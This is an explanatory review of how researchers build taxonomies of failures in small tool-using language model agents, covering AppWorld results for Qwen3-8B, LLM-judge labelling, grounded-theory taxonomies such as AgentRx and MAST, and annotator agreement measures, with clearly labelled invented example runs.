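# How researchers classify the failures of small tool-using language model agents

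## What a tool-using agent does and what its record shows

A language model agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model writes an action, a program executes it, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. Most actions are calls to software tools, such as a function that searches a mailbox or places an order. Small language models, which can run on a personal computer, fail at this work much more often than the large models behind commercial services, and their failures recur from run to run. The small models lose track of what they have done, mishandle logins, send calls that the receiving software rejects, and repeat actions that did not work.

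A failure mode is a named, recurring way that an agent goes wrong. A taxonomy is a set of failure modes with definitions and rules for assigning them. To classify failures, people or other language models read trajectories and attach labels. A trajectory is the full record of one run, with the instructions, model outputs, tool calls and tool results in order. Researchers then use the labels to guide their attempts to fix the agent.

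### One turn of the loop

When a run begins, the model's input contains standing instructions and the task. The model writes a little reasoning and then a tool call. A program outside the model extracts the call, passes it to the environment (the apps or computer that the agent operates), and appends the result to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the model calls a function that marks the task complete or the run reaches its turn limit. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, trace this cycle of thought, action and observation to a 2023 method, ReAct, and say it is still the dominant design.

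The model's weights θ do not change during a run, and only the text carries over from one turn to the next. In *Three Roles, One Model*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues (2026) write the history at turn *t* as *h*ₜ = (*o*₀, *a*₀, *o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ), where each *o* is an observation and each *a* an action. The agent draws its next action from π_θ(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ), a probability distribution over actions given the history. If a password returned at turn 3 has dropped out of the history by turn 20, the model cannot use it without fetching it again.

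Some agents act by function calling, where the model names a function and fills in its arguments. Others write short Python programs, and the interpreter can keep variables between turns. A value stored this way remains available after its text has left the model's input, though the model still needs to know the variable's name. In *AppWorld-UL*, Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 with both kinds of scaffold, meaning the code and prompts around a model that determine its input and what happens to its output. The code-writing agent completed 48.6% of the tasks and the function-calling agent 27.3%.

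To write a valid call, the model needs the tool's schema, which specifies the tool's name, its arguments and their types, and what it returns. In the music app that Chen and colleagues use as an example, the schema for `login` lists two required strings, `username` and `password`. A successful call returns an access token, a string that the service requires in later calls. A call that passes `email` instead of `username` is a schema violation, and the app will reject it. A call with the wrong password also fails, even though it fits the schema.

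### Context windows and small models

Each turn lengthens the history, and a single tool result can run to thousands of words. The context window is the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once, counted in tokens (short words or pieces of words). Once the history outgrows the window, the scaffold has to cut or summarise part of it, and the agent acts on what is left.

Small models reach this limit early because of the hardware they run on. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) count a language model as small if a consumer device can run it for one user without much delay, which in 2026 means fewer than roughly 10 billion parameters. McClendon and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, an open model of about 8 billion parameters, on a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory. At two bytes (16 bits) per parameter, the weights alone take up about 16 GB.

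The remaining memory has to hold a cache of intermediate values for every token in the context, so that the model doesn't recompute them at each step. For each token, Qwen3-8B stores 8 pairs of key and value vectors in each of its 36 layers. Each vector has 128 numbers of 2 bytes, so one token takes 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 147 kilobytes. A history of 12,000 tokens therefore takes 1.8 GB, and one of 32,768 tokens takes 4.8 GB. One run of the longer length would just fit, leaving under 3 GB for everything else. Four at once, the number that McClendon and colleagues allowed, would need about 19 GB of cache and would not fit.

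McClendon and colleagues tried two ways of fitting the model and its context into memory. One kept the weights at 16 bits and shortened the context to 12,000 tokens. The other stored each weight at 4 bits, which cut the weights to about a quarter of their size and made room for the full 32,768 tokens, but left each weight only a coarse approximation of the original. The 16-bit model with the short context completed 5.4% of tasks (nine of 168), and the 4-bit model with the long context completed 3.0% (five of 168). They read this as a sign that precision matters more than context, which may be right, but the difference is only four tasks.

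### AppWorld and other test environments

Those 168 tasks come from AppWorld, which Harsh Trivedi and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates nine everyday apps, including versions of Amazon, Spotify, Gmail and Venmo. Agents operate the apps through APIs (application programming interfaces, the calls one program uses to make requests of another). The apps have 457 API endpoints and contain the digital activity of about 100 simulated people, according to *AppWorld Normal*, a leaderboard page hosted at Princeton.

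A typical task might be to return last week's shirt and order a larger one. The agent has to find the user's password in one app, log in to another, keep the access token, look up the documentation for each call it needs, and page through results that arrive in batches. *ToolSearcher* (2026) reports an average of 9.5 different APIs per task and a maximum of 26. *HyperAgent* (2026) reports 750 tasks in total, made up of 250 scenarios with three variants each. The normal test set has 168 tasks, and the challenge set has 417 that need longer sequences of calls and may involve apps absent from the training tasks.

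AppWorld grades the result of a run, not the steps the agent took. When the agent finishes, a set of tests compares the databases with their initial state. The run passes only if the agent made every expected change and no unexpected ones. If the task asks a question, the agent's answer must also match the expected one. An agent that orders the right shirt but also deletes an email fails. The usual score, task goal completion, is the share of tasks on which the agent passes every test. A stricter score, scenario goal completion, counts a scenario only if the agent passes all its variants.

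In 2024 this was hard for every model. The table gives each model's best result on the Princeton pages *AppWorld Normal* and *AppWorld Challenge*, next to two results that *Reflective Context Learning* reported in April 2026.

| Model | Normal set | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 48.8% | 30.2% |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 24.4% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B (2024) | 13.1% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, with playbook (2026) | 89.3% | 71.9% |
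| GPT-5.4 Nano, with playbook (2026) | 89.1% | 83.7% |

The two 2026 models are light, low-cost models from Google and OpenAI. The playbook is written advice that a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, compiled from their failed practice runs. Before that revision, they scored 78.0% and 81.5% on the normal set. GPT-5.5, a larger model, scored 85.3% without such advice on the 102 challenge tasks that Chen and colleagues used to build their own benchmark. AppWorld therefore no longer separates the strongest systems very well, but an untrained 8-billion-parameter model running on a single graphics card still fails about 95% of the tasks in the normal set.

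Model size alone does not explain pass rates. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld* computes them from runs that teams submitted to the public leaderboard. Its top entry, at 73%, uses Qwen3-14B, a model slightly above the small class, while GPT-4.1 scores 62%. These scores are for whole agents, whose scaffolds may differ as much as their models.

Four other benchmarks provide evidence on the same failures. τ-bench puts the agent in a customer-service job, with a language model playing the customer. *Terrarium* (2026) counts 278 tasks in its successor, τ²-bench, which covers airline, retail and telecom service. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard tests whether a model picks the right function and fills in the right arguments. Current models do this well in a single turn, but Albayaydh and colleagues report that they do much less well over many turns. CodeGym turns programming problems into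 small interactive environments, where the model must reach the answer by calling functions one after another. Terminal-Bench gives the agent a command line and a realistic technical job. On the 89 jobs in version 2.1, Suvarna and colleagues report scores of 87.4% for the best system and 28.8% for the best small model.

### Reading a short trajectory

The following run is invented, with simplified calls in the style of AppWorld. The user has asked the agent to add the song "Blue Harbour" to a playlist named Road Trip.

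| Step | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `supervisor.show_account_passwords()` | Passwords for all the user's accounts |
| 2 | `spotify.login(username="ana@example.com", password="...")` | Access token `T1` |
| 3 | `spotify.search_songs(query="Blue Harbour")` | One match, song ID 4410 |
| 4 | `spotify.add_song(song="Blue Harbour", playlist="Road Trip", access_token="T1")` | Rejected: missing `song_id` and `playlist_id` |
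| 5 | The same call as in step 4 | The same rejection |
| 6 | `spotify.add_song(song_id=4410, playlist_id=1, access_token="T1")` | Song added |
| 7 | `supervisor.complete_task()` | Task marked complete |

Playlist 1 is actually the user's gym playlist. The run scores zero because the final check finds a song missing from Road Trip and an unexpected song elsewhere.

The task failed because the databases ended in the wrong state. An error, by contrast, is a single step that was wrong given what the task and the tools required. Steps 4 and 5 are both errors. Step 4 is a schema violation, and step 5 is a looping action, meaning a call that repeats an earlier one with the same arguments and gets the same result. Step 6 is well formed, but the model made up the number 1, which appears in no earlier result.

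A symptom is a visible sign of trouble in the record. Steps 4 and 5 have obvious symptoms, two rejection messages and a duplicated line, but the agent recovered from both, and the song would still have ended up in the wrong playlist without those steps. The critical failure step, the earliest error from which the agent never recovers, is step 6, where the environment returned a success message. A hurried reader would probably classify the run by step 4 or 5 instead.

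An agent can also make an error and still complete the task. If playlist 1 had happened to be Road Trip, the same seven calls would have passed every test, even though they included a made-up number.

The cause is harder to identify. The agent may have failed simply because it never listed the user's playlists. Or the cause may be earlier: the agent never opened the documentation for `add_song`, which would have shown before step 4 that the call needs a playlist ID. If so, steps 4 and 6 have the same cause, and the rejection that looked like a distraction was its first effect. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to restart the run at step 4 with the documentation already in the model's input and see whether the agent then looks up the right ID. Reading the trajectory more closely would not be enough. McClendon and colleagues suspect a chain of the second kind in many of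 their real runs, where a call made without documentation leads to rejections, then guesswork, and eventually a lost login.

A success rate leaves all of this out, so the run above counts the same as one in which the agent never managed to log in. For their review of 27 papers on how agents fail, Albayaydh and colleagues excluded any paper that gave only a leaderboard figure with no analysis of errors.

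The rate also doesn't distinguish between tasks a model cannot do and tasks it does occasionally. Suvarna and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B 32 times on each Terminal-Bench task. It never succeeded on one task and succeeded once on another. When they had the same model grade the 32 attempts at the second task, it marked 31 as successes. In a single trial of each task, the model would almost certainly have failed both.

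A model's measured success rate can also depend on how successes are counted. McClendon and colleagues report 5.4% for Qwen3-8B on AppWorld's normal set. They also cite another group's figures for the same model without added memory, which are 32.85% when one success in four attempts is enough and 14.97% when the four attempts are averaged. They attribute the gap to the difference in protocol. That explains the 32.85% but hardly the 14.97%, because an average over four attempts is still a rate per attempt. The two set-ups must differ in some other way, perhaps in the scaffold, the context length or the randomness in how the model picks its words, but we can't tell which from the percentages alone.

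## How one study sorted an 8-billion-parameter model's failures

McClendon and colleagues had a language model label the tasks that Qwen3-8B failed on AppWorld. It attributed 46 of the 163 failures to logins and credentials and 43 to planning. The team also read failed trajectories and proposed that many failures with different labels start when the agent uses a tool without reading its documentation. This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The captions on the main tables also seem to give the wrong version of the model.

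### The labels

The study ran Qwen3-8B in a simple ReAct-style agent from AppWorld's code that writes a block of Python at each turn. The model could write up to 3,000 tokens per reply, always took the most probable next token, and had one attempt at each task. Each failed task therefore has one trajectory and one primary label, which is the failure mode chosen to represent the whole run.

GPT-4o labeled the failures as an LLM judge, meaning a language model prompted to label or score another model's trajectory. It gave each failed task a primary category, a secondary category and a confidence score. McClendon and colleagues published the primary labels and the summed confidence in each category, but no counts of the secondary labels. The last column below is the summed confidence divided by the number of failures.

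| Primary label | Failures | Share | Summed confidence | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication or credentials | 46 | 28.2% | 39.45 | 0.86 |
| Reasoning or planning | 43 | 26.4% | 35.30 | 0.82 |
| Wrong API parameters or schema mismatch | 29 | 17.8% | 25.05 | 0.86 |
| Other | 24 | 14.7% | 20.05 | 0.84 |
| Missing API call or wrong API name | 13 | 8.0% | 11.45 | 0.88 |
| Repetition or loop | 3 | 1.8% | 2.55 | 0.85 |
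| Formatting or code block | 2 | 1.2% | 1.70 | 0.85 |
| Pagination or incomplete iteration | 2 | 1.2% | 1.65 | 0.83 |
| Context length or token limit | 1 | 0.6% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The three largest named categories cover 72% of the failures, but a few different labels could change their order. If GPT-4o had labelled two of the credential failures as planning errors, planning would rank first.

The order also depends on how the study defines its categories. A call with the wrong name violates an API's schema just as a wrong parameter does, but the study groups it with calls that the agent should have made and didn't. Depending on how many of the 13 runs in that group involved a wrong name, schema violations caused between 29 and 42 failures. The upper figure is nearly as high as the number of credential failures.

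About one failure in seven is labelled "other", a group almost as large as the API parameter group, and the taxonomy doesn't identify what went wrong in those runs. The loop category is tiny because it counts only runs in which GPT-4o labelled repetition as the main problem, and a run can easily contain a loop but get another primary label. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) report that an automatic detector found repetition in 73.7% of the same model's AppWorld runs, though in a different set-up.

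McClendon and colleagues say that the confidence-weighted scores confirm the ranking, but the weighting could hardly have changed it. GPT-4o's average confidence lies between 0.80 and 0.88 in every category, so weighting by it is almost the same as multiplying each count by 0.85. No category's share of the total changes by as much as one percentage point. The summed scores are all multiples of 0.05, as one would expect if GPT-4o picked from a few round values such as 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9. The scores would be more useful if someone had shown that GPT-4o was right more often when it was more confident, but nobody checked its labels by hand.

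McClendon and colleagues warn that GPT-4o may have introduced systematic biases and say that human annotation of a subset would strengthen the analysis. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the same test tasks in the original AppWorld evaluation, so it was diagnosing failures on many tasks that it might have failed too. It may still judge rejected calls well, because the error message is in the record. Its diagnoses of planning errors are more worrying, because the judge has to know what a good plan would have been.

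Consistent mistakes by GPT-4o would skew the counts, while random ones would mostly add noise. For instance, if it tends to name the last visible error in a trajectory, it will overcount problems that come late in a run, which may well include lost logins.

### Which runs the tables describe

McClendon and colleagues caption the table of 163 failures as results for the 16-bit model with the 12,000-token context, but that model failed 159 of the 168 tasks. The 4-bit model, which had the longer context, failed 163.

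The breakdown by difficulty supports the same conclusion. AppWorld grades its tasks from 1 (easiest) to 3, and *ACON* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of normal-set tasks at each level. These counts, combined with the pass rates that McClendon and colleagues report, give the number of failures for each version.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Failures, 16-bit model | Failures, 4-bit model |
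|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 | 54 |
| 2 | 48 | 48 | 47 |
| 3 | 63 | 63 | 62 |
| All | 168 | 159 | 163 |

McClendon and colleagues refer to 62 failures at difficulty 3, which fits only the 4-bit model. Later in the paper, they print the same nine category counts as the 4-bit model's baseline. The two versions failed different numbers of tasks, so the counts can't belong to both. The most likely explanation is that the first table's caption is wrong and the table by difficulty repeats the error. Everything below assumes that the counts belong to the 4-bit model. If so, the paper has no breakdown of the 16-bit model's failures.

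The study is also inconsistent about which tasks the team analysed. The text describes failures from AppWorld's training tasks, but the captions name the normal test set. The training set is too small to produce 163 failures from one version of the model. *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (2025) gives its size as 105 tasks, and *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) counts 90 in version 0.1.3 of the software. Running both versions of the model on the training set would give 180 or 210 runs, enough to contain 163 failures. But then it would be a coincidence that the total equals 168 minus the five tasks that the 4-bit model solved, and that the count at difficulty 3 equals 63 minus one.

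So the published counts almost certainly come from the test set. The team may have analyzed training failures first, without publishing those counts, and later repeated the analysis on the test runs. Or the paper's text may be wrong, and the team analyzed only the test runs. That would be a problem for the rest of the paper, because McClendon and colleagues used their failure analysis to design a set of repairs and then scored those repairs on the test set. If they based the repairs on test failures, the score may overstate how well the repairs would work on new tasks.

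### Failures by difficulty

McClendon and colleagues list only the three most common labels for each difficulty level. Readers can calculate the missing entries for "other" and API parameters from the overall totals, one exactly and the other two to within one run.

| Difficulty | Failures | Credentials | Planning | API parameters | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 13 | 11 | 10 or 11 | 11 |
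| 2 | 47 | 11 | 13 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 62 | 22 | 19 | 6 or 7 | 7 |

Credential failures make up 24% of the failures at difficulty 1, 23% at difficulty 2 and 35% at difficulty 3, so the whole rise comes at the last step. Planning errors go from 20% to 28% to 31%. Both shares grow by about 11 percentage points between the easiest and the hardest tasks. These figures don't really support McClendon and colleagues' conclusion that credential failures become increasingly dominant as tasks get harder while reasoning errors keep a steady presence.

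The evidence that credential failures rise with difficulty is also not very strong. If difficulty made no difference, a gap as large as the one between difficulty 3 and the two easier levels combined would turn up about one time in ten.

API parameter errors, by contrast, fall from about a quarter of the failures at difficulty 2 to only about a tenth at difficulty 3. The model probably doesn't get better at filling in arguments on harder tasks. One possible reason for the drop is that a longer run gives a rejected call more time to lead to a different failure, which the judge then labels instead. McClendon and colleagues propose roughly this explanation, but the numbers are too small to confirm it or rule it out.

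### From skipped documentation to a lost login

Their account of how a run goes wrong has five steps:

1. The agent calls an API endpoint without first reading its documentation, although its standing instructions tell it to.
2. It gets the name or type of a parameter wrong, and the app rejects the call.
3. Instead of opening the documentation now, it guesses. Each guess uses up a turn and lengthens the history.
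4. After enough failed guesses, the agent loses track of the access token that it obtained near the start.
5. It fetches the user's credentials and logs in again. This takes more turns and more context, so the agent may soon lose the new token as well.

The third step is easy to underestimate because a failed call adds more to the history than the call itself. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains similar AppWorld agents, the error trace of each incorrect call goes into the agent's context after the turn. An error trace is the interpreter's report of where the code stopped and why, and it can be longer than the line that caused the error.

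In an invented run, the user wants to pay back a friend on Venmo. The agent logs in at turn 3 and gets a token. At turn 6 it tries to send the money with an argument called `recipient`, which doesn't exist. It tries `to`, then `user`, then `friend_name`, and keeps guessing until turn 20. By then the token is no longer in its context, so it looks up the password and logs in again. It returns to guessing, loses the second token, and logs in a third time, but never sends the money.

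GPT-4o could defend at least four labels for this run:

| What the judge looks at | Label |
|---|---|
| The first rejected call, and all the guesses after it | API parameters |
| The history that no longer fits | Context length |
| The missing token | Credentials |
| The repeated logins | Loop |

The run could even be labeled a planning failure, since the agent decided to guess when it could have looked up the answer. All of these labels describe something that happened, so the judge needs a rule for choosing among them, such as "label the earliest error from which the agent never recovers" or "label whatever stopped the agent at the end". The first rule would make the Venmo run an API parameter failure, or perhaps a planning failure, and the second would make it a credential failure. McClendon and colleagues give no such rule. If runs like this one are common, the gap between 46 credential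 failures and 29 API parameter failures may partly reflect whether GPT-4o tended to label earlier or later errors.

McClendon and colleagues also draw a broader contrast between failures of reasoning and "mechanical" failures of authentication, schema compliance and context management. The same ambiguity makes this contrast hard to maintain. If a lost token results from a decision not to read the documentation and a second decision to keep guessing, as their own explanation suggests, some of the 46 credential failures are also failures of judgement. Someone who labelled runs by the origin of the failure might count many more than 43 planning errors.

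Based on a qualitative reading of the traces, McClendon and colleagues say that the separate categories "often" represent one cascading failure, but they do not report how many runs follow this chain. The trajectories could be used to count them. AppWorld agents read documentation by calling a function, so a short program could check whether the agent called it before first using each endpoint. The same program could count the rejected calls that followed and find any second login to an app where the first had succeeded. The secondary labels would also provide evidence, because if the chain is common, many runs with a primary label of credentials should have API parameters as their secondary label.

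Even a perfect match would show only that the steps tend to occur in this order. Some tasks may be hard enough to cause trouble with both documentation and logins. Testing whether the first step causes the rest would require rerunning the tasks with the documentation supplied in advance.

### Whether the tokens fell out of the context

The claim that the agent guesses because it has lost its login needs the most support, and the mistaken caption bears on this claim. McClendon and colleagues argue that on long tasks the agent usually obtains its login tokens early, and that the growing conversation then pushes them out of the "effective context window". They call this a direct consequence of the small model's limited context capacity.

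This would be plausible with a 12,000-token window. Kang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on the same 168 tasks without shortening its history and recorded the longest input it received in each run. The average was 9,930 tokens across all tasks and 11,950 on the hardest ones. A typical hard task would almost fill a 12,000-token window, even for a model that completes 56% of the tasks overall. If the scaffold cuts the oldest text first, a token from the third turn will be among the first things removed.

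But the counts come from the 4-bit model, which had a larger window of 32,768 tokens. GPT-4.1's average history on the hardest tasks would fill little more than a third of that. Qwen3-8B may produce much longer histories than GPT-4.1 because it guesses so much. It could write up to 3,000 tokens per reply, so about ten maximum-length replies would fill the window even without tool results. McClendon and colleagues don't report how long its runs actually were.

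Other figures in the study are hard to reconcile with the explanation. Almost a quarter of the failures on the easiest tasks are credential failures, though these tasks tend to be short, with GPT-4.1's longest input averaging 7,570 tokens. GPT-4o chose context length as the primary label only once in 163 runs, although it may have labelled runs by the lost access token rather than the reason it was lost. McClendon and colleagues' repairs included a summariser instructed to keep access tokens word for word, but credential failures fell only from 46 to 43.

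An agent can also fail at a login without forgetting anything. It might use the wrong username, send one app's token to another, or never look for the password. These failures would all fit under "authentication or credentials", but a larger context window would not fix them. The model may also fail to use a token that is still in its input. The word "effective" allows for this, since a model may make poor use of text that is well inside its window. In CodeGym, Chen, Singh and colleagues found that the same model, Qwen3-8B, was much more likely to repeat a call once they had deleted the record of it, but that it also repeated calls whose record was still there in full. This suggests that the model fails both when information is missing and when it doesn't use information it has.

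Comparing the two versions of the model could help test whether tokens are lost because the history outgrows the window. If so, the 16-bit model, whose window is little more than a third as long, should lose them more often and earlier. The team had 159 failed runs from that model, on the same tasks and with the same agent code. The two versions also differ in numerical precision, but a much higher share of credential failures in the 16-bit runs would have supported the explanation, and a similar share would have counted against it. Readers can't make the comparison because the paper prints the 4-bit counts under both names.

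## Building a taxonomy by reading trajectories

GPT-4o labelled Qwen3-8B's failures on its own. For *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), people read 170 failed trajectories, derived nine categories from them, and labelled each run by its critical failure step. The annotators agreed closely, but other teams have reached similar agreement on quite different categories, and the most common failure mode depends on what a team decides to count.

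### From marks in a trajectory to nine categories

Grounded theory is a method from sociology in which researchers derive categories from their material instead of starting with a fixed list. Barke and colleagues applied it to three kinds of agent. They ran GPT-4o on 115 retail tasks from τ-bench and kept the 39 failures. They added 42 runs of Flash, which diagnoses incidents in cloud services, and 44 runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents that browse the web and handle files under the direction of an "orchestrator". The work went as follows:

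1. Three annotators read the trajectories independently and marked every failure, meaning any point where the agent made no progress towards a correct outcome. They included errors that the agent later fixed.
2. For each mark, they wrote a code (a short, concrete description of what happened), with the step number and a reason.
3. They picked out the critical failure step in each run.
4. They compared new codes with old ones, reused old ones where they could, and periodically merged related codes into broader categories.
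5. They stopped developing categories when new trajectories brought no new kinds of failure, a point that researchers call saturation.
6. They froze the definitions, relabelled the earlier runs and labelled the rest.

In one Magentic-One run, the agents had to find a research paper and search its text. The annotators recorded two failures by the web-browsing agent to download the PDF. The orchestrator then gave the job to a file-handling agent, which downloaded the paper but tried to open it at a path that did not exist, and the agents never recovered. Barke and colleagues classified this error, at step 33, as the critical failure and labeled it invented information. The Who&When dataset, where the run was first published, attributes the failure to the web-browsing agent at step 3.

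Teams need to read more runs to reach saturation when their categories are narrower. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies 3,211 failed runs with 26 narrow labels, grouped into 11 broader categories and then into six. Random samples of 50 runs contained every broader category but on average only 81% of the narrow labels, and even samples of 2,000 occasionally missed a narrow label. Barke and colleagues' initial 125 runs are therefore probably enough for nine broad categories, but they could easily lack a rare, specific failure.

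Human teams miss some failure modes. In *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026), language models did the coding and, across two benchmarks, produced 15 categories that had no match in the human-made taxonomy. Two people checked the 15 categories, and each judged 13 to be genuine failure modes.

Barke and colleagues used the last 45 runs, which came from other researchers' collections, to test whether the frozen categories carry over to new systems. The published shares account for 44 of the 45. The test is fairly weak, because people choosing from a fixed list can nearly always find something that fits. Also, five of the runs were Magentic-One runs from Who&When, so their system wasn't new.

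Reading took 20 to 24 minutes per trajectory, or 62.5 hours in total, counting each trajectory once. Three people labelled 30 of the trajectories to measure agreement, which would add about 22 hours. Neither figure includes the time spent merging codes.

### What the nine categories contain

The table shows the percentage of each group's failed runs that fall into each category. The last column gives the number of runs, calculated from those percentages.

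| Category | What happened at the critical step | τ-bench | Flash | Magentic-One | Held-out runs | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of tool output | The agent drew a wrong conclusion from a result | 20.5 | 33.3 | 34.1 | 33.3 | 52 |
| Instruction or plan adherence failure | It skipped a required action or added an unplanned one | 20.5 | 23.8 | 18.2 | 33.3 | 41 |
| Under-specified user intent | It lacked information it needed and went ahead or got stuck | 33.3 | 19.0 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
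| Invention of new information | It made up, changed or left out facts without any basis | 2.6 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 17 |
| Intent–plan misalignment | It misunderstood the goal | 15.4 | 0 | 9.1 | 6.7 | 13 |
| Guardrails triggered | A safety filter or website blocked it | 0 | 0 | 20.5 | 2.2 | 10 |
| System failure | It could not reach a tool | 2.6 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0 | 8 |
| Intent not supported | No available tool could do the job | 5.1 | 0 | 6.8 | 2.2 | 6 |
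| Invalid invocation | It sent a malformed call | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 1 |

Misread results and departures from instructions are common in every group. The other categories depend heavily on the setting. A third of the τ-bench failures came from missing information, typically something the agent could have asked the customer for, but none of the Magentic-One failures did. Blocks caused a fifth of the Magentic-One failures and none of those in τ-bench, where the agent never visits a real website. The overall ranking of categories therefore partly reflects how many runs of each kind the team collected.

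Only one run in the benchmark failed because of a malformed call. GPT-4o gave a similar label to 29 of Qwen3-8B's 163 failures on AppWorld. The difference may come from the models, since the τ-bench agent ran on the much larger GPT-4o. It may also come from the labelling rule, because a malformed call that the agent later corrects can't be the critical step. The number of malformed calls among all the marked failures would help separate these explanations, but Barke and colleagues don't report it.

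Barke and colleagues' taxonomy also has no category for credential failures, the largest group among Qwen3-8B's failures. To help annotators choose between similar categories, they wrote a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each. An annotator could label a call sent without its access token an invalid invocation, because an argument is missing, or a triggered guardrail, because the checklist gives "login required" as an example of a block. If the agent had obtained the token but ignored it, the annotator might choose a third category. The 46 credential failures would probably be split among several categories and no longer stand out as a group.

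### Cohen's kappa

Two people will agree on some labels by luck, especially when one label is very common. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

*p*ₒ is the share of runs on which the two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Suppose each annotator uses four labels, applying them to 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the runs. They would agree by chance on 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30 of the runs. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.71. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level expected by chance.

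Barke and colleagues had three annotators label the same 30 trajectories. The kappas for the three pairs of annotators were 0.93, 0.87 and 0.90, and the team reports a mean of 0.89. If the 30 trajectories had roughly the same mix of categories as the whole benchmark, chance agreement would be about 19%, and a kappa of 0.9 would mean two or three disagreements per pair. One more disagreement would then lower a pair's kappa by about 0.04, so these kappas are high but not very precise.

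Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is very high. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), two reviewers accepted or rejected 180 failure labels that a colleague had proposed. They made the same decision 97.2% of the time, but kappa was only 0.53. Both reviewers accepted nearly every label, so they would have agreed about 94% of the time by chance.

### One run, three ways of counting

In this invented run, the user has asked the agent to pay Ben half of the March electricity bill.

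| Step | Action | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the user's email for electricity bills | February, $84; March, $96 | None |
| 2 | Notes that the March bill is $84 and looks up Ben's Venmo account | Account found | Misread tool output |
| 3 | Logs in to Venmo with the email password | Rejected | Credentials |
| 4 | Repeats step 3 | Rejected | Loop |
| 5 | Looks up the Venmo password and logs in | Access token | None |
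| 6 | Sends Ben "42 dollars" | Rejected: amount must be a number | Schema violation |
| 7 | Sends Ben 42 | Payment made | None beyond step 2 |
| 8 | Marks the task complete | Task fails: Ben should have received $48 | None |

An annotator who records all errors gives this run four labels. An annotator who must pick one primary label without a rule might well pick credentials, because the login trouble takes up three of the eight steps. An annotator who looks for the critical failure step picks the misread bill, because the agent recovered from the other errors.

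Suppose a team has ten failed runs, and six are like this one. In the other four, the agent reads the bill correctly, tries the wrong Venmo password, repeats the same call four times and gives up. An annotator might give those four runs the primary label "loop", because repeated calls fill most of the record.

| Failure mode | All errors | Primary label | Critical failure step |
|---|---|---|---|
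| Loop | 22 (50%) | 4 (40%) | 0 |
| Credentials | 10 (23%) | 6 (60%) | 4 (40%) |
| Misread tool output | 6 (14%) | 0 | 6 (60%) |
| Schema violation | 6 (14%) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 44 | 10 | 10 |

Each column has a different failure mode at the top, so a developer would start by fixing repeated calls, logins or how the agent reads results, depending on which column they saw.

Counting all errors also gives long runs most of the weight. Barke and colleagues marked 402 failures in their first 125 runs. Magentic-One accounted for 35% of those runs and 73% of the failures. One run had 22 failures. The first ten were all for the web-browsing agent not having found arrival times for the right date, and the next eight were for the orchestrator repeatedly trying to get the answer by email.

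A single primary label avoids this problem but hides whatever else went wrong. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which tested agents that can consult a stronger model, reports both primary and secondary labels. On a coding benchmark, the secondary labels showed that agents often ignored the advice if something outside the agent decided when to give it. According to *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), a single-label distribution can mean less when more items fit several labels. In the invented example, every item fits several labels.

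People find it harder to agree on a full set of labels than on one. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators each labelled 536 cases. On average, a pair of annotators chose the same primary category in 90% of cases but exactly the same set of categories in only 65%.

### MAST and AgentAtlas

MAST, the best-known taxonomy of agent failures, covers systems in which several agents work together. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) also used grounded theory to build it, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* It has 14 failure modes in three groups: system design (44% of all labels), misalignment between agents (32%) and checking of results (24%). Because a run can have several labels, these percentages aren't comparable with the one-label-per-run figures for Qwen3-8B. Step repetition is the most common mode, at 15.7% of labels. GPT-4o chose repetition as the primary label for 1.8% of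 Qwen3-8B's failures, but the different counting methods could explain much of that gap.

Several MAST modes, such as ignoring another agent's input, can't occur when an agent works alone. Barke and colleagues found that MAST has no equivalent for four of their categories: invalid invocation, intent not supported, guardrails triggered and system failure. When they ran an automatic version of their method on 1,022 MAST trajectories, 7.6% got one of these four labels.

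Cemri and colleagues illustrate one MAST failure mode, information withholding, with a failed login in AppWorld. The agent that operates the phone app doesn't tell the supervising agent what format the username must have, so repeated logins fail and the supervisor gives up. GPT-4o, using the categories from the Qwen3-8B study, would presumably have labelled this run "authentication or credentials". Both labels are accurate, but MAST's describes the communication between the agents, while the other describes the login.

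The taxonomies so far use one label for both a mistake and its role in the run's failure. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) separates the kind of mistake from its impact. The kinds include a wrong tool, a wrong argument, a missed constraint, a misread observation and a failure to recover. The impacts are an unsafe side effect, a privacy leak, a wrong final state, unnecessary cost, or none. A wrong argument in a search may only lead to an extra call, but one in a payment can send money to a stranger. A developer who cares most about safety could sort the same failures by impact instead of by kind and get different priorities.

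Mazaheri and Mazaheri's categories differ substantially from AgentRx's nine, though they say they adopt them with minor changes in terminology. They add categories for looping, contaminated memory and unsafe trust in outside content, and leave out system failures and unsupported requests, so results from the two can't be pooled category by category.

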